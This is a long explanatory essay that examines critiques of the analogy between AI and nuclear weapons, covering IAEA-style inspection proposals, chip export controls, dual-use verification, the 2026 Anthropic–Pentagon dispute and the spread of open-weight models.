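# Critiques of the Nuclear Analogy for AI: Dual Use, Diffusion and Intangibility

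## What the comparison with nuclear weapons is used to argue

The nuclear analogy compares artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons or nuclear energy to judge how dangerous AI is or to decide how governments should control it. Heads of AI companies, ministers, UN officials and academics use it to argue for different policies, including an international inspectorate, a national crash programme and a ban on exporting chips. Critics reply that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much for the lessons to carry over. Whether a particular difference matters depends on what the speaker is using the comparison for.

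### Fissile material, inspections, model weights and chips

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the two ways to get it, which are enriching uranium in centrifuges and reprocessing spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Few states have been able to do either on an industrial scale. A power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium, so a country can have nuclear electricity without being close to building a bomb.

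The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 depends on that gap. Most states have joined as countries without nuclear weapons, promising never to acquire any and keeping access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Five states that already had the bomb kept it and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

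The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes peaceful nuclear energy and helps to ensure that its members keep to the NPT. It works with more than 170 member countries, according to the news site Quartz. It checks compliance through safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring of nuclear material. A state declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors then visit, measure the material, compare it with the state's records, and install seals and cameras. If someone has diverted uranium to a weapons programme, the measurements should not match the records. The agency can report a state to the UN Security Council but cannot force it to comply. Quartz calls the agency's record on the spread of nuclear technology mixed.

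AI has its own raw materials. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well. Those final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has the file containing them and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero estimated that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's supply.

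### Who makes the comparison, and for what

The best-known proposal is an IAEA for AI. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever expected future systems far more capable than any that existed then to need "something like an IAEA". For any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help make the scheme workable. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

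Altman repeated the idea in New Delhi in February 2026. He said the world may need such a body to coordinate AI internationally, and that it would have to respond rapidly as circumstances change (*OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*, Asharq Al-Awsat). He has also suggested a domestic version modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA to promote safe use of AI.

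Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an AI Frontiers essay against the analogy, names him among those who have held up the IAEA as a guiding example. In Dublin in October 2026, he called for some kind of international body to set standards for the development and safe use of AI, according to ABC Color's *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). Such a body need not look much like the IAEA, since civil aviation also has an international body that sets standards.

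American officials tend to invoke an earlier part of nuclear history, the wartime Manhattan Project that built the first bombs. Gibbons (2026) collects examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In 2024, a congressional commission on economic and security relations with China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", which Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes as typical of the Trump administration's language.

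Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the comparison to argue against selling advanced chips to China. In January 2026, as the United States was moving to let the chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 processors there, he said in an interview at Davos, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He argues the point more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, which calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. He estimates that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and expects the decisive period to fall within those years. He rejects the claim that America wins by spreading its technology around the world, likening this to arming North Korea and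 then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. A chip is an ingredient, closer to a centrifuge than to a nuclear weapon, and most of what people do with chips is harmless. The underlying argument is about denying a rival a scarce input, and it holds even if a chip is not like a bomb. But the strong wording still invites an objection. In *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It’s Building It Anyway*, Thompson (2026) quoted the remark to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in an interview and asked why the law should let private firms build AI for profit if it is like nuclear weapons.

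These policies conflict with each other. An inspectorate restrains every country, including the one that proposes it. A Manhattan Project is meant to develop the technology before anyone else does, and an export ban is meant to slow one rival while the others continue. A person could accept any one of these policies, reject the rest, and still believe that AI resembles nuclear weapons in some important way.

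### The case for the comparison

Scholars have defended the analogy more carefully than politicians have. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 of their works and collected their reasons in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

Most arguments that use the comparison start from the scale of the possible harm. If advanced AI could endanger whole societies, nuclear weapons are governments' closest experience with such a technology. Many people in the field accept the premise. Klyman and Piliero cite the statement in which leading machine-learning scientists listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Elon Musk's view that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Amodei worries more specifically that a sufficiently powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, or to attack the satellites that detect launches, in which case a nuclear arsenal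 would no longer protect its owner.

The second similarity is rivalry between great powers. Scholars describe this rivalry more carefully than politicians do. They tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy like electricity, but they still recognise the strategic problem. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, modelled a technology race by combining the security dilemma of nuclear rivals with the uncertainty and first-mover rewards of a patent race. In the model, investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Closely matched rivals pose a particular risk.

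Even critics of the comparison accept that both technologies have a physical bottleneck. Klyman and Piliero call this the one fortunate similarity, since a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a frontier model requires advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware gives governments a means of control that data and algorithms do not, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. O'Keefe bases a proposal on this bottleneck, called "Chips for Peace" after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs from non-members.

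Nuclear history also makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. According to a study by Zaidi and Dafoe that Hatz draws on heavily, statesmen between 1944 and 1951 gave real consideration to ideas that would normally have looked naive. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report set out a scheme for such control, and in 1946 the United States proposed a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. Nations would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation with control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

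The plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise Moscow's belief that the plan would cement American dominance, and conclude that no rival will consider an AI scheme fair if it locks in one country's lead. By contrast, they argue, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping further spread. Defenders of the analogy therefore treat the episode both as evidence that governments will consider drastic measures in a crisis and as a warning about how such measures fail.

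### Four ways of using nuclear history

Hatz's review matters to the dispute because she examined how scholars use the comparison, while most critics assess how accurate it is. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that combined nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", then followed up reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or were about extending existing treaties to particular AI applications.

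The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- **The early development of a transformative technology.** Much of this work concerns secrecy. Ord, for instance, points to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concludes that nobody should put off AI safety research in the hope of keeping a secret lead.
- **International security and strategy.** This covers races, deterrence and the control of key inputs.
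- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the most frequent model here, and most of the works that discuss it also stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** These authors look at nuclear power more than at weapons, and take from it ideas about liability, incident reporting and making developers show that their risks stay below a set threshold.

Hatz finds three uses for the nuclear comparison that do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. First, scholars borrow strategic concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares attack because the other could still destroy it, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any state from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Second, scholars look for lessons in failures such as the Baruch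 Plan. Third, they widen the range of options that policymakers will discuss, since an international monopoly has been seriously proposed before.

An agency that does for AI what the IAEA does for uranium would work only if AI resembled uranium in the respects that make the IAEA effective. There must be something scarce to count, it must be possible to find, and governments must agree enough about the danger to let inspectors in. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires a close similarity that her three uses of the analogy do not.

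An objection therefore counts only against a use of the analogy that relies on the disputed feature. If a critic shows that a file of weights can cross a border unnoticed, that weakens the case for an agency that would account for weights as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. It doesn't undermine the lesson of the Baruch Plan, which concerns how a rival reacts to an unequal bargain and has little to do with the technology's physical form. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to examine why scientists kept building something they feared, and finds their reasons eerily close to those of AI developers. The objection doesn't affect this comparison either, because the comparison relies on a likeness between the people, not the devices.

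Hatz's distinction does not answer every objection to the comparison, though. She selected works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so her sample can show that the comparison has several functions but not how often it misleads. Borrowed concepts also carry assumptions. Deterrence by sabotage, for example, works only if states can detect a rival's bid for superintelligence and reach its data centres, and a critic may fairly challenge those assumptions. OpenAI's 2023 proposal partly follows the nuclear model, since it copies the IAEA's inspections but would track compute and energy instead of fissile material.

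### The objections

Klyman and Piliero set out the comparison in a two-column table in 2024. On the side of likeness they put, among other things, catastrophic risk, dual use (both peaceful and harmful applications), military value, arms races and the danger of miscalculation. They judge the differences more significant. Only AI, in their list:

- is general purpose;
- is not highly regulated;
- gives advantages that do not level off, as those of a nuclear arsenal do;
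- has a decentralised industry behind it;
- is often openly available;
- has not yet caused mass deaths;
- has private companies in the lead;
- gains strength from other emerging technologies;
- can resemble human intelligence;
- is becoming much cheaper.

Other critics add the difficulty of detecting and inspecting software, disagreement among experts about the risks, and the speed and uncertainty of AI's development.

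Some of these objections apply to one use of the comparison but hardly to another, as Klyman and Piliero's recommendations show. They reject copying the approach taken to nuclear weapons, yet they want the United States and China to share safety technology, as the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These cryptographic locks restrict access to a weapon, and each side was safer if the other had them too.

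The argument resumed in autumn 2026, mostly among nuclear policy specialists. Panda (2026) argued in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people trying to verify limits on AI can learn from the long and difficult history of nuclear verification. In an October podcast discussion, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

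Gibbons, writing in late September, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and the Manhattan Project framing is one of the main ones she criticises. She wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which a programme dedicated to racing would hardly provide. But she writes that the nuclear comparison helps in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving so much to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can also decide alone to release a model that others may later use to harm millions of people.

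## The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology built by companies

In their June 2025 AI Frontiers essay against the nuclear framework, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that its strategic value grows gradually, and that it has no input which suppliers can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium. The first two arguments would hold even if chips were as easy to control as plutonium.

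### Many uses and no single threshold

Nuclear fission has peaceful uses, but it became important in world politics because of weapons. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that fears about the bomb repeatedly come up in debates about it. They expect AI's main uses to be commercial, along with military uses such as decision-support tools, which help officers make choices but don't destroy anything themselves. They think a nuclear framework draws too much attention to weapons and too little to economic gains.

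This objection counts heavily against any scheme to hold AI the way states hold warheads. The Baruch Plan's monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities would have affected few people's daily work, because few people needed uranium. A monopoly on AI would affect software firms, hospitals and schools. The objection is much weaker against someone who mentions nuclear weapons only to convey how bad the worst outcome could be, since a technology with thousands of harmless uses can still have a terrible one.

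Horowitz and Kahn consider the risk that AI might give unskilled people the knowledge to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They say it deserves serious attention, but in 2025 they were unsure whether it was "real or merely hypothetical". They added that having more physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier for a country to acquire, and that nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons.

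*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) now provides better evidence. It compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

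These were tasks done on a computer, and someone who answers well at a screen may still fail in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that benchmarks don't show whether novices can apply a model's advice through long and complicated work, and that studies of hands-on laboratory work have been rare and mostly very small or short. Still, the help with knowledge is no longer hypothetical, at least in biology, though the finished weapon may still be. The PhD comparison is even weaker now, since a doctorate requires years at a university, while a model can help anyone with an account the same day. But none of this makes AI more like a bomb, because it suggests a danger spread over many individuals, and the NPT binds states.

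The second argument is about what a country gains by having the technology. With nuclear weapons, Horowitz and Kahn write, "you either have them or you don't", and even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states must treat its owner. They cite the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 on Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, which followed years of worry that Iran would cross that threshold. An old aircraft carrier or machine gun has no such effect, because its value depends on how well it performs, and the same is true of AI.

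If the critics are right, a treaty that divides the world into haves and have-nots would have no obvious event to prevent. The NPT's drafters could aim to stop countries from building a first bomb, but AI negotiators would have to pick a level of performance, and ordinary commercial systems might pass it within a few years.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could give its creator a lasting advantage and so bring back the threshold, though they call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". This concession is important because OpenAI's leaders proposed their inspectorate for superintelligence, not for the chatbots of 2023. The continuous-value argument works against that proposal only if AI will not reach such a threshold.

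It also does not weaken the case for slowing a rival down. If every improvement is worth something, a two-year lead is worth more than a one-year lead, and that is enough to support Amodei's case for denying China advanced chips.

### Reactor fuel and bomb fuel

The obvious reply to the argument from generality is that nuclear technology is dual use too. The machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet governments found a way to permit the first use and forbid the second. Perhaps they can do the same for AI.

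They managed it partly because uranium can be measured. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) puts reactor fuel at 3 to 5% and weapons-grade uranium at 90%. The IAEA's definitions separate low-enriched from high-enriched uranium at 20%. An inspector can test a sample to find out whether it is above or below 20%, whatever the plant's owner says the uranium is for.

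The line is thinner than those percentages suggest. John Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, works through the arithmetic in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort:

- Making a kilogram of 5% reactor fuel from natural uranium takes about 7.3 units.
- Making a kilogram of 93% bomb material takes 19.7 kilograms of that fuel, which have already absorbed about 144 units of work.
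- Finishing the job takes another 58 units.

Uranium that is ready for a power station has already had 71% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. At 20% enrichment, the figure is about 90%, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Holdren also calculates that the roughly 2,900 modern centrifuges needed to fuel one large reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for about 15 to 30 bombs a year.

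Even a thin line between civilian and military uses is useful. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had an estimated 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the 5% that today's standard reactors use or the almost 20% that suits some advanced designs. That enrichment level alone gave other governments a reason to worry.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that military and civilian uses are separable in nuclear technology, because of enrichment, but inseparable in AI. On this view, restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible", because the two are the same technology put to different uses.

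That goes a little too far, since people have proposed lines. OpenAI's compute threshold is one, but it measures a project's size rather than its purpose. A test of dangerous abilities comes closer. An evaluator can ask a model questions about virology or weapon design and score the answers. But a vaccine researcher needs much of the same knowledge, so a high score does not indicate a purpose the way uranium enriched to 60% does. The score also depends on how skilfully the evaluator questions the model.

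### Why states let inspectors into nuclear plants

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think "dual use" is too blunt a term to settle the matter, because nearly all technology is dual use to some degree. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they replace it with two separate scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Where military and civilian activity look alike, states need more inspection to catch cheating.

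Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector will learn about matters unrelated to the treaty, and the less willing a state will be to let the inspector in.

Vaynman and Volpe then examined the history of arms control for 24 technologies. The results fall roughly into this pattern:

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy or armed forces |
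|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with little or restricted inspection, as with warships and combat aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology | Almost no agreements, as with drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970 |

The table puts nuclear technology in the bottom row because a plant that enriches uranium for fuel looks the same from outside as one that enriches it for bombs. The difference is measurable, but someone has to go inside to take the sample. An American official said in 1967 that what happens in such facilities "is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

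States tolerate nuclear inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from the military and the rest of industry. A visitor to a reactor learns very little about the host's tanks or its car industry. West German officials negotiating over the NPT feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concerns about anything outside the civil nuclear programme. This separation helped the NPT as much as having a measurable line did, and perhaps more.

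Military AI is hard to control because a government might have to reveal a system's inner workings to prove that it has no military purpose, and because the country's banks and army may run similar systems. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that international controls on military AI face insurmountable obstacles.

Their evidence supports a weaker claim. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology, so their prediction about AI goes beyond the cases they used to test their theory. They also describe a technology that changed category. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so American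 analysts could tell them apart, and the superpowers reached an agreement. Military AI might likewise become easier to recognise, but it is harder to imagine AI as a whole becoming confined to a small part of the economy.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) takes a more hopeful view. It expects AI inspectors to face many problems that nuclear inspectors already know, such as restricting companies as well as governments, protecting secrets, and checking national inventories of dual-use items. It also warns that states will probably be less willing to accept costly checks while AI security remains a low priority. Counting items is a real option, but it leaves the problem of purpose unsolved, because a complete inventory would show how much AI equipment a country has but not what the equipment is doing.

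Nuclear technology is also dual use, so dual use alone does not ruin the comparison. But this does not show that an agency could separate peaceful from military AI as the IAEA separates peaceful from military uranium. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit what others do with AI rather than what they possess, but admit that a state could then respond only after the damage is done.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

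Companies build the most advanced AI, unlike the first atomic bombs, which governments built. This difference became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the American military under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He said that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

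Hegseth then announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made a formal determination on 3 March under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is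 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it.

The fear of an unreliable supplier would make sense for any important software. The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a much larger claim in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published within days of the break. He took Amodei's remark about North Korea literally, observing that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has the bomb. If AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, he argued, then a company that controls AI is building a power base to rival the American military. And if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". In his view, Anthropic could accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy it or remove Amodei.

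Readers disagreed about what kind of argument Thompson was making. Gruber (2026) reports that the journalist Nilay Patel called it "a full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber read it as a case against letting corporations set defence policy. Thompson believes that elected officials should decide, but his main point, which he calls "much more basic and brutal", is a prediction about what states do when someone threatens their power.

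If one accepts the premise, the prediction is hard to escape. Anyone who compares AI to nuclear weapons when asking for export controls should expect the government to apply the comparison at home. But the premise was not true in March 2026, when Thompson himself wrote that current models were "obviously not yet so powerful that they rival the U.S. military". His argument explains why a clash might come, but it gives no reason for blacklisting a company over the models of that spring. By April, Stratechery was calling Anthropic's newest model undoubtedly the most powerful in the world and noting that the company thought it too powerful to release publicly. Thompson saw grounds for cynicism about that, but he also pointed out, citing the boy who cried wolf, that a repeated warning can eventually come true.

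He doesn't fully follow the comparison himself. He thinks open-source AI is safer because the best defence against AI will be more AI, but few people would accept the same argument for making nuclear weapons widely available.

The economics writer Noah Smith sided with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, although he is friends with Amodei. Smith argues that a state must keep a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. People in the industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. If they are right, Smith argues, a company that demands full control of frontier AI is demanding private ownership of a weapon that powerful, and no government will agree to that.

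Smith also quotes Dean Ball, who makes the best objection to what Hegseth did. Ball accepts that the military should probably refuse contracts that let a supplier set policy, but he thinks the sensible response was to cancel the contract. By threatening to ruin the company, Ball argues, Hegseth showed every other business that it keeps its property only while the government has no use for it. Ball and Smith can both be right, because Ball is describing how a government ought to treat a supplier and Smith is describing how it will treat a rival.

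When Smith discusses ordinary users, he drops the nuclear comparison and compares AI to cars instead. He argues that the public may own cars, even though a driver can kill a crowd, because controlling cars like guns would wreck the economy. This is the argument from generality again, and Smith makes it even though he expects AI agents to become more dangerous than tanks.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered Thompson later in March in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He agrees that the Pentagon could have walked away, and says he would probably have done so in Hegseth's place. He also agrees that no government would let the only company able to build nuclear weapons veto their use, but he denies that AI is in that position, for two reasons.

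Patel writes that a nuclear bomb "does one thing", whereas AI is "closer to the process of industrialization itself". By Thompson's logic, the state could have requisitioned any factory during the industrial revolution and destroyed any manufacturer that refused its terms. Free societies instead banned or regulated particular weapons and uses. Patel would do the same with AI by forbidding acts that would be unacceptable if a human did them, such as cyberattacks. He would also limit what the government may do, for example in surveillance.

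His other reason is competition, since the Pentagon could have bought from one of Anthropic's half a dozen rivals. He concedes that if a single firm gained an insurmountable lead and could take over the world, it should not be private. He says the real disagreement is over how likely that is, because he expects AI to stay "much more multi-polar than they do".

If AI does stay competitive, Patel has shown that the government doesn't need to seize a company to get the technology. His historical argument is weaker. He lists nuclear weapons among the products of industrialisation, but governments controlled the uranium for those weapons rather than just banning harmful uses and leaving the rest to the market. Laws against harmful uses suit harms that a society can survive once and then punish. Governments controlled uranium because punishment after a nuclear explosion would come too late, as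 it would after the release of an engineered virus.

Patel's argument also applies to the proposal for a domestic regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Anthropic has written that governance of the most advanced AI may need to be closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation than to today's approach to software. Patel objects that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are vague enough for a government to use against any model it dislikes, including one that refuses to help with surveillance. A government has more to gain from abusing its power over AI than over reactors, because people get news and advice from AI.

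Jack Clark of Anthropic offered a third position when Derek Thompson (2026) pressed him on private ownership in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*. Clark said that AI is "like a factory that produces cars, micro scooters, animals, and nuclear weapons", and that society has to decide which products may leave the factory. Anthropic worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American warhead stockpile, to test its models' knowledge of nuclear technology and avoid releasing it. Clark said a company should find such areas and work with government to "take that capability surface off".

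Clark has a good answer if the dangerous abilities can be separated from the others. The state keeps what resembles a weapon, and companies sell everything else. Nuclear weapons are probably the easiest case, because few people outside government need to know how to build one. Clark raises biology as a harder case, where technology that could greatly speed up research is valuable to the world but can't simply be released to everyone.

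His answer helps even less with the quarrel over surveillance, where the company refused a use that the state wanted. Patel estimates that a cheap open-source model could process one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold annually. The model would only be describing pictures, as it does for a blind person or an online shop, so there is no weapon-like part for Anthropic to remove.

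## The objection that software is easy to copy and hard to inspect

The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly what a state would need to make one bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line can copy it in about 13 minutes. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the store 8 kilograms short, which an inspection should reveal, but copying the weights leaves the original complete, so there is no shortfall to find. The copy can then be copied any number of times.

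### Copying and running a current model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in four bits each, and Lambda, a company that rents out AI hardware, says the file is about 1.56 terabytes. The same 10-gigabit line would copy it in 21 minutes, and a 100-megabit home connection would take about a day and a half.

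Running the model is harder. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the easiest way is to use eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips. The model barely fits on a single server with eight B300s, and it needs at least 16 B200s.

Kimi K3 also runs on older hardware. On 28 July, the day after the weights came out, the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, which it rents out for a total of $64 an hour. A user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on 16 H200s. In January, Washington was moving to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

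So hardly anyone can run such a model at home, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group can run one on rented chips. At Hyperstack's price, a year of continuous use costs about $560,000.

### How far open-weight models have spread

Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far it trailed closed models, whose weights are not public, by counting the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. The gap was 64 days at release and had grown to 93 by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

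Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar estimate by a different method. It compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, and finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind.

Both figures may make the open models look better than they are relative to closed ones. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. K3.1 Pro also does less well in rankings based on real use. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site ITHome, places it first among open-weight models but only 13th overall on a leaderboard drawn from users' sessions with AI agents. Even so, a government that denies a rival access to today's best closed model probably delays that rival by only months.

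A developer's last good chance to limit an open-weight model is before release. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the version that anyone can download is still far more capable at hacking than its predecessor.

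Governments have mostly not restricted open releases. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but the draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The exemption for public technology is realistic, since requiring a licence could not remove the copies already in circulation.

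### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Michael Aaron Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, and access began to return the next day.

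Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run only on servers that Anthropic controls, so one letter to the company was enough to stop every customer in the world from using them. No uranium exporter can stop customers from using fuel it has already delivered. But the order was crude, because it was aimed at foreigners and cut off Americans too.

Export law is poorly suited to access to hosted models. American export rules have long covered software and source code, but Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that they were designed for discrete transfers. A customer of a hosted model never receives the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubts that such access counts as an export. It considers the theory that each answer might itself be a controlled export, but objects that the letter targeted the models and did not mention individual outputs.

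Cody thinks the reversal showed that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. He may be right, but Anthropic also agreed to additional safeguards before the controls ended, so the order may have helped secure those safeguards even though it failed as a barrier.

Such an order would achieve very little with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could take down its download page and stop serving the model, but anyone who already had the file could keep running and sharing it.

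Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, places the episode in a longer history of controls on intangible goods such as software and data, which have been far less effective than controls on physical ones. In the classic case, American law restricted the export of strong encryption software in the 1990s, so supporters of the program PGP printed its source code in books, which they could lawfully send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

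His generalisation fits released weights very well but hosted models less well, because a hosted model stays in one place and users receive only its answers. A government can control such a model as long as the company keeps the weights secure and nobody publishes an equivalent. Judging by Raschka's figures, an equivalent may be published within a few months.

### Can chips play the part of uranium?

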